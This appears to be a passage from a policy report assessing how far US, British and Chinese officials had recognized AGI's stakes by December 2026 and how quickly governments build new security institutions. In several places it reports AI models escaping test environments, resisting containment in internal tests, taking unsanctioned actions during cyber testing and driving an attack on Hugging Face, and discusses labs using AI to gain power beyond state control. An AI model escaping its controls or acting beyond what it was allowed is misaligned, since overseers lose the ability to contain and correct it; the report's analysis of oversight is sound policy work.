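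This test is too strict for the belief that AGI is near. A government can expect AGI and do little because it lacks the legal power, can't agree on a remedy or fears making things worse. Buchanan's defense is coherent on that point, but it is much less convincing for the belief that a lab could gain decisive capability. Someone who expected a company to be able to overrule the government within three years would be unlikely to be content with leaving the problem to the next administration. Buchanan said his successors would have to address national security and economic strength, and chip controls target a foreign rival. The interview is good evidence that an important adviser thought AGI was near, but it offers little sign that he feared the labs' own power.

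Another commenter objected that "the government" is too large and incoherent to know anything complicated, since some teams would understand AGI and others would not know where to begin. That is a good objection to the interview's title, and it is the reason to track five steps instead of one. A third commenter suggested that a government knows something once it turns its full attention to it. The reply was that officials have often done this and still misunderstood the subject, as when the United States banned supersonic flight over land and left little reason to solve the problem of sonic booms. A government could likewise commit billions to AI while seeing it only as an economic race.

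Awareness can also disappear when the people who have it leave. Buchanan's approach depended on his successors, and one commenter pointed out that the new administration was deliberately breaking with the old one's institutional knowledge. An agency with permanent staff and a budget can also lose some of its knowledge, but it would take more than one resignation.

### Calling everything superintelligence

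A government can also use the term without holding the belief behind it. In the September 29 executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump told executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that this was already a technical term for AI much smarter than humans.

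The order gives the new name to everything the law already calls AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that this covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people. That includes email spam filters. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) likewise found that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

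Trump has said that the technology "might be too super" at times and calls for some care. The order is mostly a celebration of what AI can do for Americans. It is a public statement by the country's most powerful official that AI matters, but it doesn't commit the government to any view about when AI will surpass people or whether a company could use such a system against the state. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, objected that Congress would reserve the term "Super Intelligence" for frontier models at or close to that level. That distinction is useful because a budget line for "Super Intelligence" could now pay for anything from an automated help desk to a defense against a rogue AI.

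The definition may still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal one. If that definition were based on superhuman ability, someone in the government would have to decide which systems meet it, which would be closer to an official assessment than the renaming was.

The administration also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force brings together senior officials with access to intelligence, so it could help the government recognize AGI's stakes much sooner. But its members may not yet agree on what worries them, and the recent work Giella mentions is guidance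 on AI compliance.

### An assessment the public cannot see

Officials may understand much more than they say. A task force run by the head of the intelligence agencies could easily have a secret assessment of the labs. If it concluded that one lab might gain decisive capability, officials would have good reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of alerting that lab. A government could therefore have awareness and an official assessment without making a public statement.

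Agreement and commitment are harder to hide. A secret project needs experts, secure buildings and money, and members of Congress usually have to approve the money. Only a few of them were told about the Manhattan Project, but it drew so many physicists out of universities that attentive colleagues noticed. A modern equivalent would have to recruit from a small group of AI researchers whose job changes people follow closely.

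Another reason for doubt is that the survey's respondents said the government has no reliable way to benchmark frontier models and so has to take labs' claims "on faith", in the words of the report quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Respondents may not have known about the most secret programs or felt free to mention them. Even so, a secret assessment by an agency that can't test the models would depend heavily on what the labs chose to tell it.

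Public silence is therefore weak evidence about what individual officials believe, and somewhat better evidence that the government has not committed itself. Forecasters should allow for a secret assessment of the stakes, but they should not use that possibility to defend every prediction of a timely takeover, because outsiders could not tell whether a completely secret plan existed.

### The strongest models are inside the labs

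Even a well-informed official mostly sees the models that labs release, while the strongest ones are usually deployed internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

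Employees who are worried about a model are more likely to talk anonymously to a reporter than colleagues who aren't, so the article may exaggerate the alarm. But there is clearly a gap. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself described an unreleased "Model 2" in an August risk report. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one Anthropic saw with its first Mythos model earlier in the year.

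The gap between the models a lab uses internally and those it sells shortens the warning governments get. If a lab uses each new model internally for six months before selling it, officials who judge AI by what is on sale are six months behind. If research then doubles its pace, the same six-month delay covers what used to be a year of progress, leaving officials twice as far behind in capability.

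Governments would find it harder to recognize AGI's stakes if labs stopped releasing their best models. Mills found that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use because the models seemed too dangerous to sell. This might protect the public from misuse, but it would also remove the product launches, independent benchmarks and everyday experience that show outsiders how fast AI is improving. The voluntary federal scheme of June 2026 would not help much, because it offers officials early access before a release, and a lab with no release planned would have no deadline for showing them anything.

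Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, anticipated this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They argued that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, with almost no governance of that use. They feared, among other things, that a company could use AI to speed up its own research and accumulate enormous power before outsiders detected it. They called for oversight of internal use and for labs to share selected information with governments. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside experts can learn a lot with the right access, but officials who read only the redacted, published version would miss much of it.

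### What labs must report about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct attempt to make labs report on internal use. A large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

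These reports could alert officials to a model that evades its developer's control, but they are less likely to reveal that a lab is approaching decisive capability. The law defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through routes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model could double the speed of research without causing any such incident. The lab also writes the assessment itself and sends only a summary, which goes to a state emergency office instead of the national security officials who would have to act. A quarterly schedule would produce three summaries in a nine-month warning period.

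New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Quick reports help after something has visibly gone wrong, but officials won't learn from them about a model that is working as its developer hoped.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, evaluate and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. But its definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab that automated its research with a model it never sold could argue that these duties did not apply. The Commission might answer that the model was essential to products the lab did sell, for example because it generated their training data. The act's introductory text partly supports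 that answer, since it exempts purely internal uses only when they are not essential to a product or service for others. If officials had to win this argument before seeing the model, they would lose time they might not have.

### Whether public shocks can do the job

The public has still learned about unreleased models because of what they did, and officials didn't need access to a lab to hear about it. Mills points out that an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta reported models escaping their test environments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber testing.

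Shocks also persuade people who are unmoved by reports. In February 2026, warnings from AI insiders hardly registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios's *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). One of Axios's sources said the Hugging Face attack in July made even the labs more cautious about building stronger models. Every agency and member of Congress learns of a dramatic event on the same day, so they could reach an agreement within weeks that would otherwise take years.

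But officials can't choose when a shock comes. The companies published the mathematical results when they were ready, and the attack happened because safeguards failed. A careful lab with good security might move toward decisive capability without producing a shock. National security practitioners are split on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered, according to the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey.

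Officials can also draw the wrong lesson from a shock. An AI proof of a famous conjecture shows that AI is very capable, and may convince an official that AGI is near. An escaped agent suggests that labs need better security. Neither event shows how fast a lab is improving its next model, how much computing power it could redirect, or whether it could resist a government order. Officials need access to the lab to learn these things. Public events would settle whether a lab could resist an order only if one successfully did, which would be too late for a warning.

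## How far governments had recognized AGI's stakes by December 2026

Federal efforts to monitor the labs go back to October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defense. It required developers of very powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, as the Cairo Review notes. They also had to report training runs that were under way or planned, so a lab could not avoid reporting by not releasing a model.

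The order was aimed at models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. So by 2023 officials had acknowledged in writing the risk of losing control of AI. They had legal authority to demand the reports but no say over what a lab did next. This narrow commitment ended when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, while the Commerce Department was still working on detailed rules.

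### Racing China

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Unlike the project Aschenbrenner forecast, this one would have left private companies running the work, with multiyear government contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. The commissioners feared that China would get AGI first, and they did not discuss what an American company might do with it. Congress never created the program. A year after the recommendation, Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is an Energy Department effort to use AI in scientific research.

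The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, was mostly about removing regulations and building data centers and chip factories. It also proposed considering a state's AI rules when making decisions about federal funding. On safety, it called for model evaluations, national security assessments, work on biosecurity and research into how models work internally. Officials knew that advanced AI carried risks, but they treated most of those risks as something to study while the industry moved ahead.

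AGI entered federal law in December 2025. That July, Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Congress adopted a version of it in the annual defense authorization act (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025), which renamed the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but kept AGI among its duties.

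The law gave the Secretary of Defense until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and most of the services' second-ranking officers sit on it. The committee must analyze which kinds of AI could lead to AGI and over what period, find out whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a strategy for the Pentagon's own use of such systems, including ways for people to override them. It must meet at least every three months. Its report to Congress, which will include a public, unclassified part, is due by January 31, 2027, and its mandate ends in December 2027.

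Section 1535 is the best evidence that Congress takes near-term AGI seriously, because it orders a committee of very senior officials to study the question by a fixed date. But it provides no funding, and Lawfare points out that it doesn't define AGI. It also covers only two sources of danger, foreign adversaries and the military's own use of AI, so the committee has no duty to examine what an American lab could do with AGI. The law requires no public output before the January report, so outsiders have little basis for judging how hard the committee has worked.

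Three weeks after the act became law, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", which treats AI as a way to win wars. In June 2026, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought a temporary committee was not enough.

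### Mythos and the order of June 2, 2026

One AI model influenced the administration more than three years of reports had. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it had found thousands of vulnerabilities by early June. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

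Officials responded with both alarm and interest. Some publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Google and Microsoft agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports cited in the Cairo Review. Officials who are alarmed by a model may also want to use it, which gives them a reason not to slow its maker down.

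The White House had an executive order ready in May but dropped it hours before the signing. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes this to reported concerns from David Sacks, a venture investor who had advised Trump on AI. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other partners received it. The order Trump signed on June 2 was much the same but, importantly, reduced the maximum to 30 days. Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

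The signed text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defense against hackers. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their networks and form a clearinghouse where government and industry share information about software flaws. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

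Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The order rules out any mandatory license or permit for new models.

A benchmark of hacking ability is an odd way to detect AGI. If a lab built a model that tripled the speed of the lab's research but was only average at breaking into computers, the NSA would have no reason to call it a covered model. In practice, a model that is very good at writing software will usually be good at attacking it too, so the benchmark would probably identify many of the systems that matter. But it wouldn't show how quickly the lab is moving toward its next model, which is what officials need to know.

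The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. It also describes a shift since Biden's order, from making AI safe toward protecting it from external threats such as cyberattacks. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, sees a broader change in the aim of policy, from protecting the public from AI to strengthening the nation through it. In a June 5 memorandum that fits this description, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to help companies secure their data centers.

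### Control without a statute

The new framework's legal authority is less clear than its funding. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order cites no statute, and argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no law authorized. Yet within weeks the government was deciding who could use the newest models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely.

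The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this system amounts to licensing, whatever term the order uses. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but refused to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what it contained. Reddy explains that labs would join even without a legal duty because the benchmark is secret, so a company must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, and because officials help decide which partners get early access.

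The Center describes the rules in Biden's order as small compared with what Trump's officials have assembled. That is fair for models a company wants to sell. But Biden's order required more for models a lab keeps to itself, because the lab had to report on training even if it planned no release.

These events show that officials who agree on what they fear can act within two months of a shock and finish a more detailed plan two months after that. In this case they feared cyberattacks, and that fear justified the control they took over who received a model and when. They left the labs free to use their own models as they liked.

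### The September accord

By mid-September, several tech chief executives were asking for regulation, but neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide it, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On September 29, Trump instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

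The companies agreed to four layers of checks. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team would verify that the monitoring worked. An external auditor would assess those controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive the results and make sure problems were fixed. The listed risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. The last risk was listed after a series of incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

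The accord addresses loss of control more fully than the June order. It covers training as well as release, and includes what a model might do on its own initiative. But it created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

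The four layers would also do little to limit a lab's own power. They are meant to ensure that models obey the company, and the auditors report to its board. A lab could pass every audit and still approach decisive capability. Reliable control over its models would make that capability more useful to its executives, who could trust the AI to carry out their orders.

### The task force

A few days later, Trump put four officials in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that is supposed to carry the accord forward. They are intelligence director Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the government's personnel director Scott Kupor. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. It answers to the president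 and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and with groups such as consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

Ferguson has some legal power of his own. His agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, so the government has at least used an existing power in response to loss of control. The investigation also covers METR, whose work at Anthropic gave the government the best public evidence that AI research was accelerating. Being under investigation may make it harder for METR to get that kind of access again.

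The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, its members commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third could include a lab's power over others if the advisers read it broadly. None of the three covers when AGI will arrive. The task force could also lead to more self-policing. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

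On December 3, the White House announced dates for the promises in the accord. By December 31, each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. These commitments are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no findings until well into 2027.

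### Congress

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills but had not agreed on what to do (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). OpenAI supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee more than other companies did (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) cites Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). On the day of the accord, Johnson stood beside Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

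The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover AI that builds better AI, the process most likely to shorten the warning period. Both proposals would stop the labs' most dangerous work without putting officials in charge of it.

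A few lawmakers have raised the possibility of nationalization in proposed legislation. The Cairo Review cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning. The phrase also appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and develop options for government oversight, including nationalization. It would not require the government to nationalize anything, but the government could decide faster in an emergency if the department had already studied how to take over a lab.

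None of these bills has become law, and neither has the Frontier Act or the AI Kill Switch Act, two recent proposals that the Center for American Progress regards as early attempts to deal with advanced models. Congress has passed section 1535 and some narrower provisions, including one in the same defense act that requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. So far, lawmakers have responded to Aschenbrenner's worry about espionage with advice to companies.

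### The argument over state control

People can support state control of AI without believing that AGI is near. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying their owners, which he calls a question of sovereignty. But he also describes the industry's leaders as con men and wonders whether they predict catastrophe to inflate share prices. He objects to a few rich men holding a dangerous technology that threatens people's jobs, and would presumably object just as much if AGI were decades away.

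Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects outright government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing deals because all of them would have officials choosing which companies and technical approaches succeed. In his view, competition discovers what works, and political management would replace it with favoritism and stagnation. He would rather deal with concerns about AI through broad taxes or general regulations. This is a strong argument about ordinary economic policy, but it has little bearing on a company that could defy the government, since taxes and regulations work only on companies that have to obey them.

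Opinion on this does not split neatly by party. Thierer criticizes Sanders, who wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, as well as Trump administration officials who have discussed taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the interest in ownership comes from people who want to share AI's profits rather than control the labs. Within the administration, those who talked about an FDA for AI lost at least part of the argument in May to those who shared Sacks's concerns.

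In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Such widespread concern makes it easier for politicians to act after a shock, but it doesn't settle which action they should take. Concern about survival is at least as strong a reason for a ban as for a government takeover.

### Britain and China

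Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said more in public about the speed of AI than Trump has. In a speech on November 30, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, he warned that AI might be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement that people must always keep control. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, and will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

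Britain already supports its commitment with a publicly funded AI Security Institute whose staff can test frontier models. But the institute cannot legally require a company to hand over a model, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Most of the leading labs are American, and although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, its parent company is in California. Britain might therefore recognize AGI's stakes before the United States does and still have to persuade the US government to act.

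Chinese leaders also speak of human control, but they say less about when AGI might arrive. In its account of Trump's November talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to the Cairo Review, the official formula for military AI is "safe, reliable, controllable", with final authority resting with the state. Chinese scholars of military AI list superintelligence as a long-term risk, after nearer ones such as autonomous weapons. These official phrases don't imply that AGI is only a few years away.

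On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Under the draft, officials would also learn more about what Chinese labs have built. Such controls would strengthen an already powerful state whether or not its leaders expect AGI soon.

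### The furthest step on each belief

The three governments seem much closer in their views on AI's general importance than on the two beliefs that matter most for a timely takeover. The table shows the furthest step each had visibly reached by early December 2026.

| Belief | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matters for the economy and defense | Commitment | Commitment | Commitment |
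| AGI is near | Awareness, with a Pentagon assessment due in January 2027 | Public statement | No clear public sign |
| A lab could gain decisive capability | Awareness among a few officials and lawmakers | No clear public sign | No clear public sign, but the state already claims the final say |

Whether the US government had recognized that AGI was near is a close call. The commission's 2024 report officially called for a race to AGI, but its argument was mainly about China, and neither Congress nor the main agencies adopted it. Section 1535 addresses the right question but has not yet produced a public answer. A classified assessment may exist, but fear of hackers, fear of China and a wish to help American industry explain nearly all of the administration's public measures without one.

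That was enough for officials to delay a model's release, but it gives them little reason to want permanent control over research inside a lab. Anyone who forecasts a state takeover therefore has to explain what would change officials' view of the labs themselves, and when.

The US government has two chances to recognize AGI's stakes in early 2027. The Pentagon committee's report is due on January 31, and the task force's 120 days end about two weeks later. Even if both groups concluded that AGI was near and that a lab might soon be able to refuse the government, Congress and the agencies would still have to agree on a response. Under the short warning described earlier, which ends around August 2027, they would have about six months to agree on one and carry it out.

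## How long new national security institutions take to build

Neither the Pentagon committee nor the Super Intelligence Force could supervise a lab. If the government decided, based on their findings in early 2027, that someone should, it would need experts, computers and legal authority that no single agency now has, and it might create a new institution to bring them together. The second premise of the timing objection is that governments build such institutions slowly. Since 1939, the United States has built enough institutions in response to new threats and technologies to test that claim.

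Building an institution involves four consecutive delays. The first runs from a trigger, the event or evidence that brings a problem to leaders' attention, to their decision to create the institution. The second runs from that decision to legal authority, which may require a new law or only an order. The third ends when the institution opens, with a leader and staff at work, and the fourth ends when it can do its job well.

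### Eight American institutions

The table covers the first three intervals. Each entry gives the month a step occurred and, in brackets, the number of months since the previous step.

| Institution | Trigger | Decision | Legal authority | Opening | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Einstein's letter reaches Roosevelt, Oct 1939 | Dec 1941 (26) | Jan 1942 (1) | Aug 1942 (7) | 34 |
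| Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, Aug 1945 | Oct 1945 (2) | Aug 1946 (10) | Jan 1947 (5) | 17 |
| ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Sputnik, Oct 1957 | Nov 1957 (1) | Feb 1958 (3) | Feb 1958 (0) | 4 |
| NASA | Sputnik, Oct 1957 | Apr 1958 (6) | July 1958 (3) | Oct 1958 (3) | 12 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Terrorist attacks, Sept 2001 | June 2002 (9) | Nov 2002 (5) | Jan 2003 (2) | 16 |
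| Director of National Intelligence | Terrorist attacks, Sept 2001 | Aug 2004 (35) | Dec 2004 (4) | Apr 2005 (4) | 43 |
| Cyber Command | Malware on classified networks, Oct 2008 | June 2009 (8) | June 2009 (0) | May 2010 (11) | 19 |
| Space Force | No single event | June 2018 | Dec 2019 (18) | Dec 2019 (0) | 18 from decision |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* dates the Army's creation of the Manhattan District, the project's formal organization, to August 1942, while the National Park Service dates it to June. The Department of Homeland Security legally existed from January 2003, but most of its agencies did not join it until March.

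In the seven cases with a clear trigger, the median time from trigger to opening was 17 months. Leaders took a median of eight months to decide to create the institution, and it opened a median of eight months after that decision. The time to decide varied much more, ranging from one to 35 months, while the time from decision to opening ranged from three to 18. The two slowest institutions were slow mainly because leaders took years to commit to them.

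The Manhattan Project shows that a government can respond to a warning within days but take years to commit to a large program. Roosevelt's uranium committee first met ten days after he heard about Einstein's letter, then spent only small sums for almost two years. In May and July 1941, two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences supported more research but gave no assurance of an early weapon. That July, a British report estimated that about ten kilograms of purified uranium would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in roughly two years. Five months later, the United States committed to a full-scale effort.

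A specific plan from scientists the president trusted persuaded the government to act after a general warning had not been enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic may work more like Einstein's letter than the British report, because officials can learn from it that AI research has sped up, but not what a lab could do to the state, or when.

### What made the fast ones fast

ARPA and NASA were both created after highly visible shocks. Sputnik passed over the United States, and two months later the country's first attempt to launch its own satellite ended in an explosion on the launch pad in front of the world's press. Congress had begun hearings in November, and by January a Senate subcommittee had heard 73 expert witnesses. According to NASA, the launch of a much heavier Soviet satellite in May gave Congress a strong incentive to pass the NASA bill.

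A shock speeds up the creation of a new institution only if leaders agree on what to build. The attacks of September 2001 were a much greater shock than Sputnik, but President George W. Bush resisted creating a new department for nine months, until June 2002, because he preferred a small White House office that coordinated the existing agencies. Creating the position of Director of National Intelligence took even longer because the case for it depended on a commission that did not report until July 2004.

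The institutions that were built quickly also had existing organizations to build on. NASA absorbed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had been doing aviation research since 1915. About 8,000 NACA employees became NASA employees on October 1, 1958, according to NASA. They brought three large laboratories and a budget of $100 million, about $1 billion in today's money. NACA engineers had been studying crewed spaceflight since 1952, so NASA could send companies the specifications for a crewed capsule six weeks after it opened.

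The Space Force likewise opened on the day its law took effect because it took over an existing Air Force command. ARPA had much less of an existing organization to take over, but it also needed less because it was a small office that paid companies, universities and the armed services to do the research.

Money and wartime powers mattered most for the atomic bomb project. Roosevelt needed no new law, and funds were plentiful once the country was at war. Two days after a high-level meeting approved the project's arrangements in December 1941, the program gave physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 for his work on separating uranium. The Army's first commander moved cautiously and put off buying a site in Tennessee. Within two days of taking over, his replacement, Leslie Groves, acted to get the site. He also won the project a higher priority for scarce materials. Leaders saved more time by pursuing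 four ways of making bomb fuel at once, before they knew which would work, and later by taking the most promising ones straight from research to industrial production.

A government that wanted to control AGI could have some of these advantages. Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face might supply the shock, and Congress can appropriate money quickly in an emergency. Finding an existing agency to convert is much harder. The NSA has staff with security clearances and classified computers, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have both, plus long experience guarding weapons secrets. But neither has thousands of people who already know how to train frontier models, whereas NACA had people who knew how to design aircraft and spacecraft. Most people who can train frontier models work at frontier AI labs, so the closest equivalent to NACA is one of those labs, and the government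 doesn't own any of them.

### Operation Warp Speed

A government can also run a large program through agencies it already has, as the United States did with Operation Warp Speed, its effort to produce Covid vaccines. The government declared a public health emergency at the end of January 2020 and announced the program in mid-May, with about $10 billion in funding. Regulators authorized the first vaccine on December 11, seven months after the announcement and less than eleven after the declaration.

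A former pharmaceutical executive and an Army general led the program, which did not need a new department. Health agencies that already funded vaccine research chose the candidates, and the Army's contracting and logistics staff handled much of the buying and transport. The government paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, much as Groves had paid for several ways of making bomb fuel. A health agency had begun funding Moderna's vaccine in April, before the program had a name.

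An AGI program on this model could start within weeks of a decision. The Pentagon could manage the contracts, the NSA could test models, and the national laboratories could provide secure computers. Aschenbrenner expects a similar program, perhaps a joint venture between the AI labs, the large cloud companies and the government.

Warp Speed is good evidence that the government can quickly help companies do what they already want to do, but it provides little evidence of how quickly officials could learn to supervise a company that did not want them there. The vaccine companies wanted to make vaccines, and the government wanted to buy them. Officials did not need the final say over the science, and Pfizer developed its vaccine without federal development money, relying instead on a large advance order.

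The program also slowed where it depended on others. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then, partly because the states and hospitals that had to give the injections were not ready.

### Opening is not competence

No official history records when an institution became competent, so the length of the fourth interval depends on which achievement one uses to mark competence. The Manhattan District tested a bomb 35 months after it opened. NASA sent its first astronaut into space 31 months after it opened. Cyber Command declared itself fully operational within six months of opening, but its planned 133 teams were not all fully operational until May 2018, eight years after it opened.

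The Department of Homeland Security has the best-documented troubles. It combined 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the merger on its list of high-risk programs the month the department opened. Four years later, the head of the GAO told the Senate that the merger was still high-risk (Walker 2007, *Management and Programmatic Challenges Facing the Department of Homeland Security*). The department had no overall plan for combining its parts and no team dedicated to doing so. Auditors had never given its financial statements a clean opinion, and first did so for its 2013 accounts.

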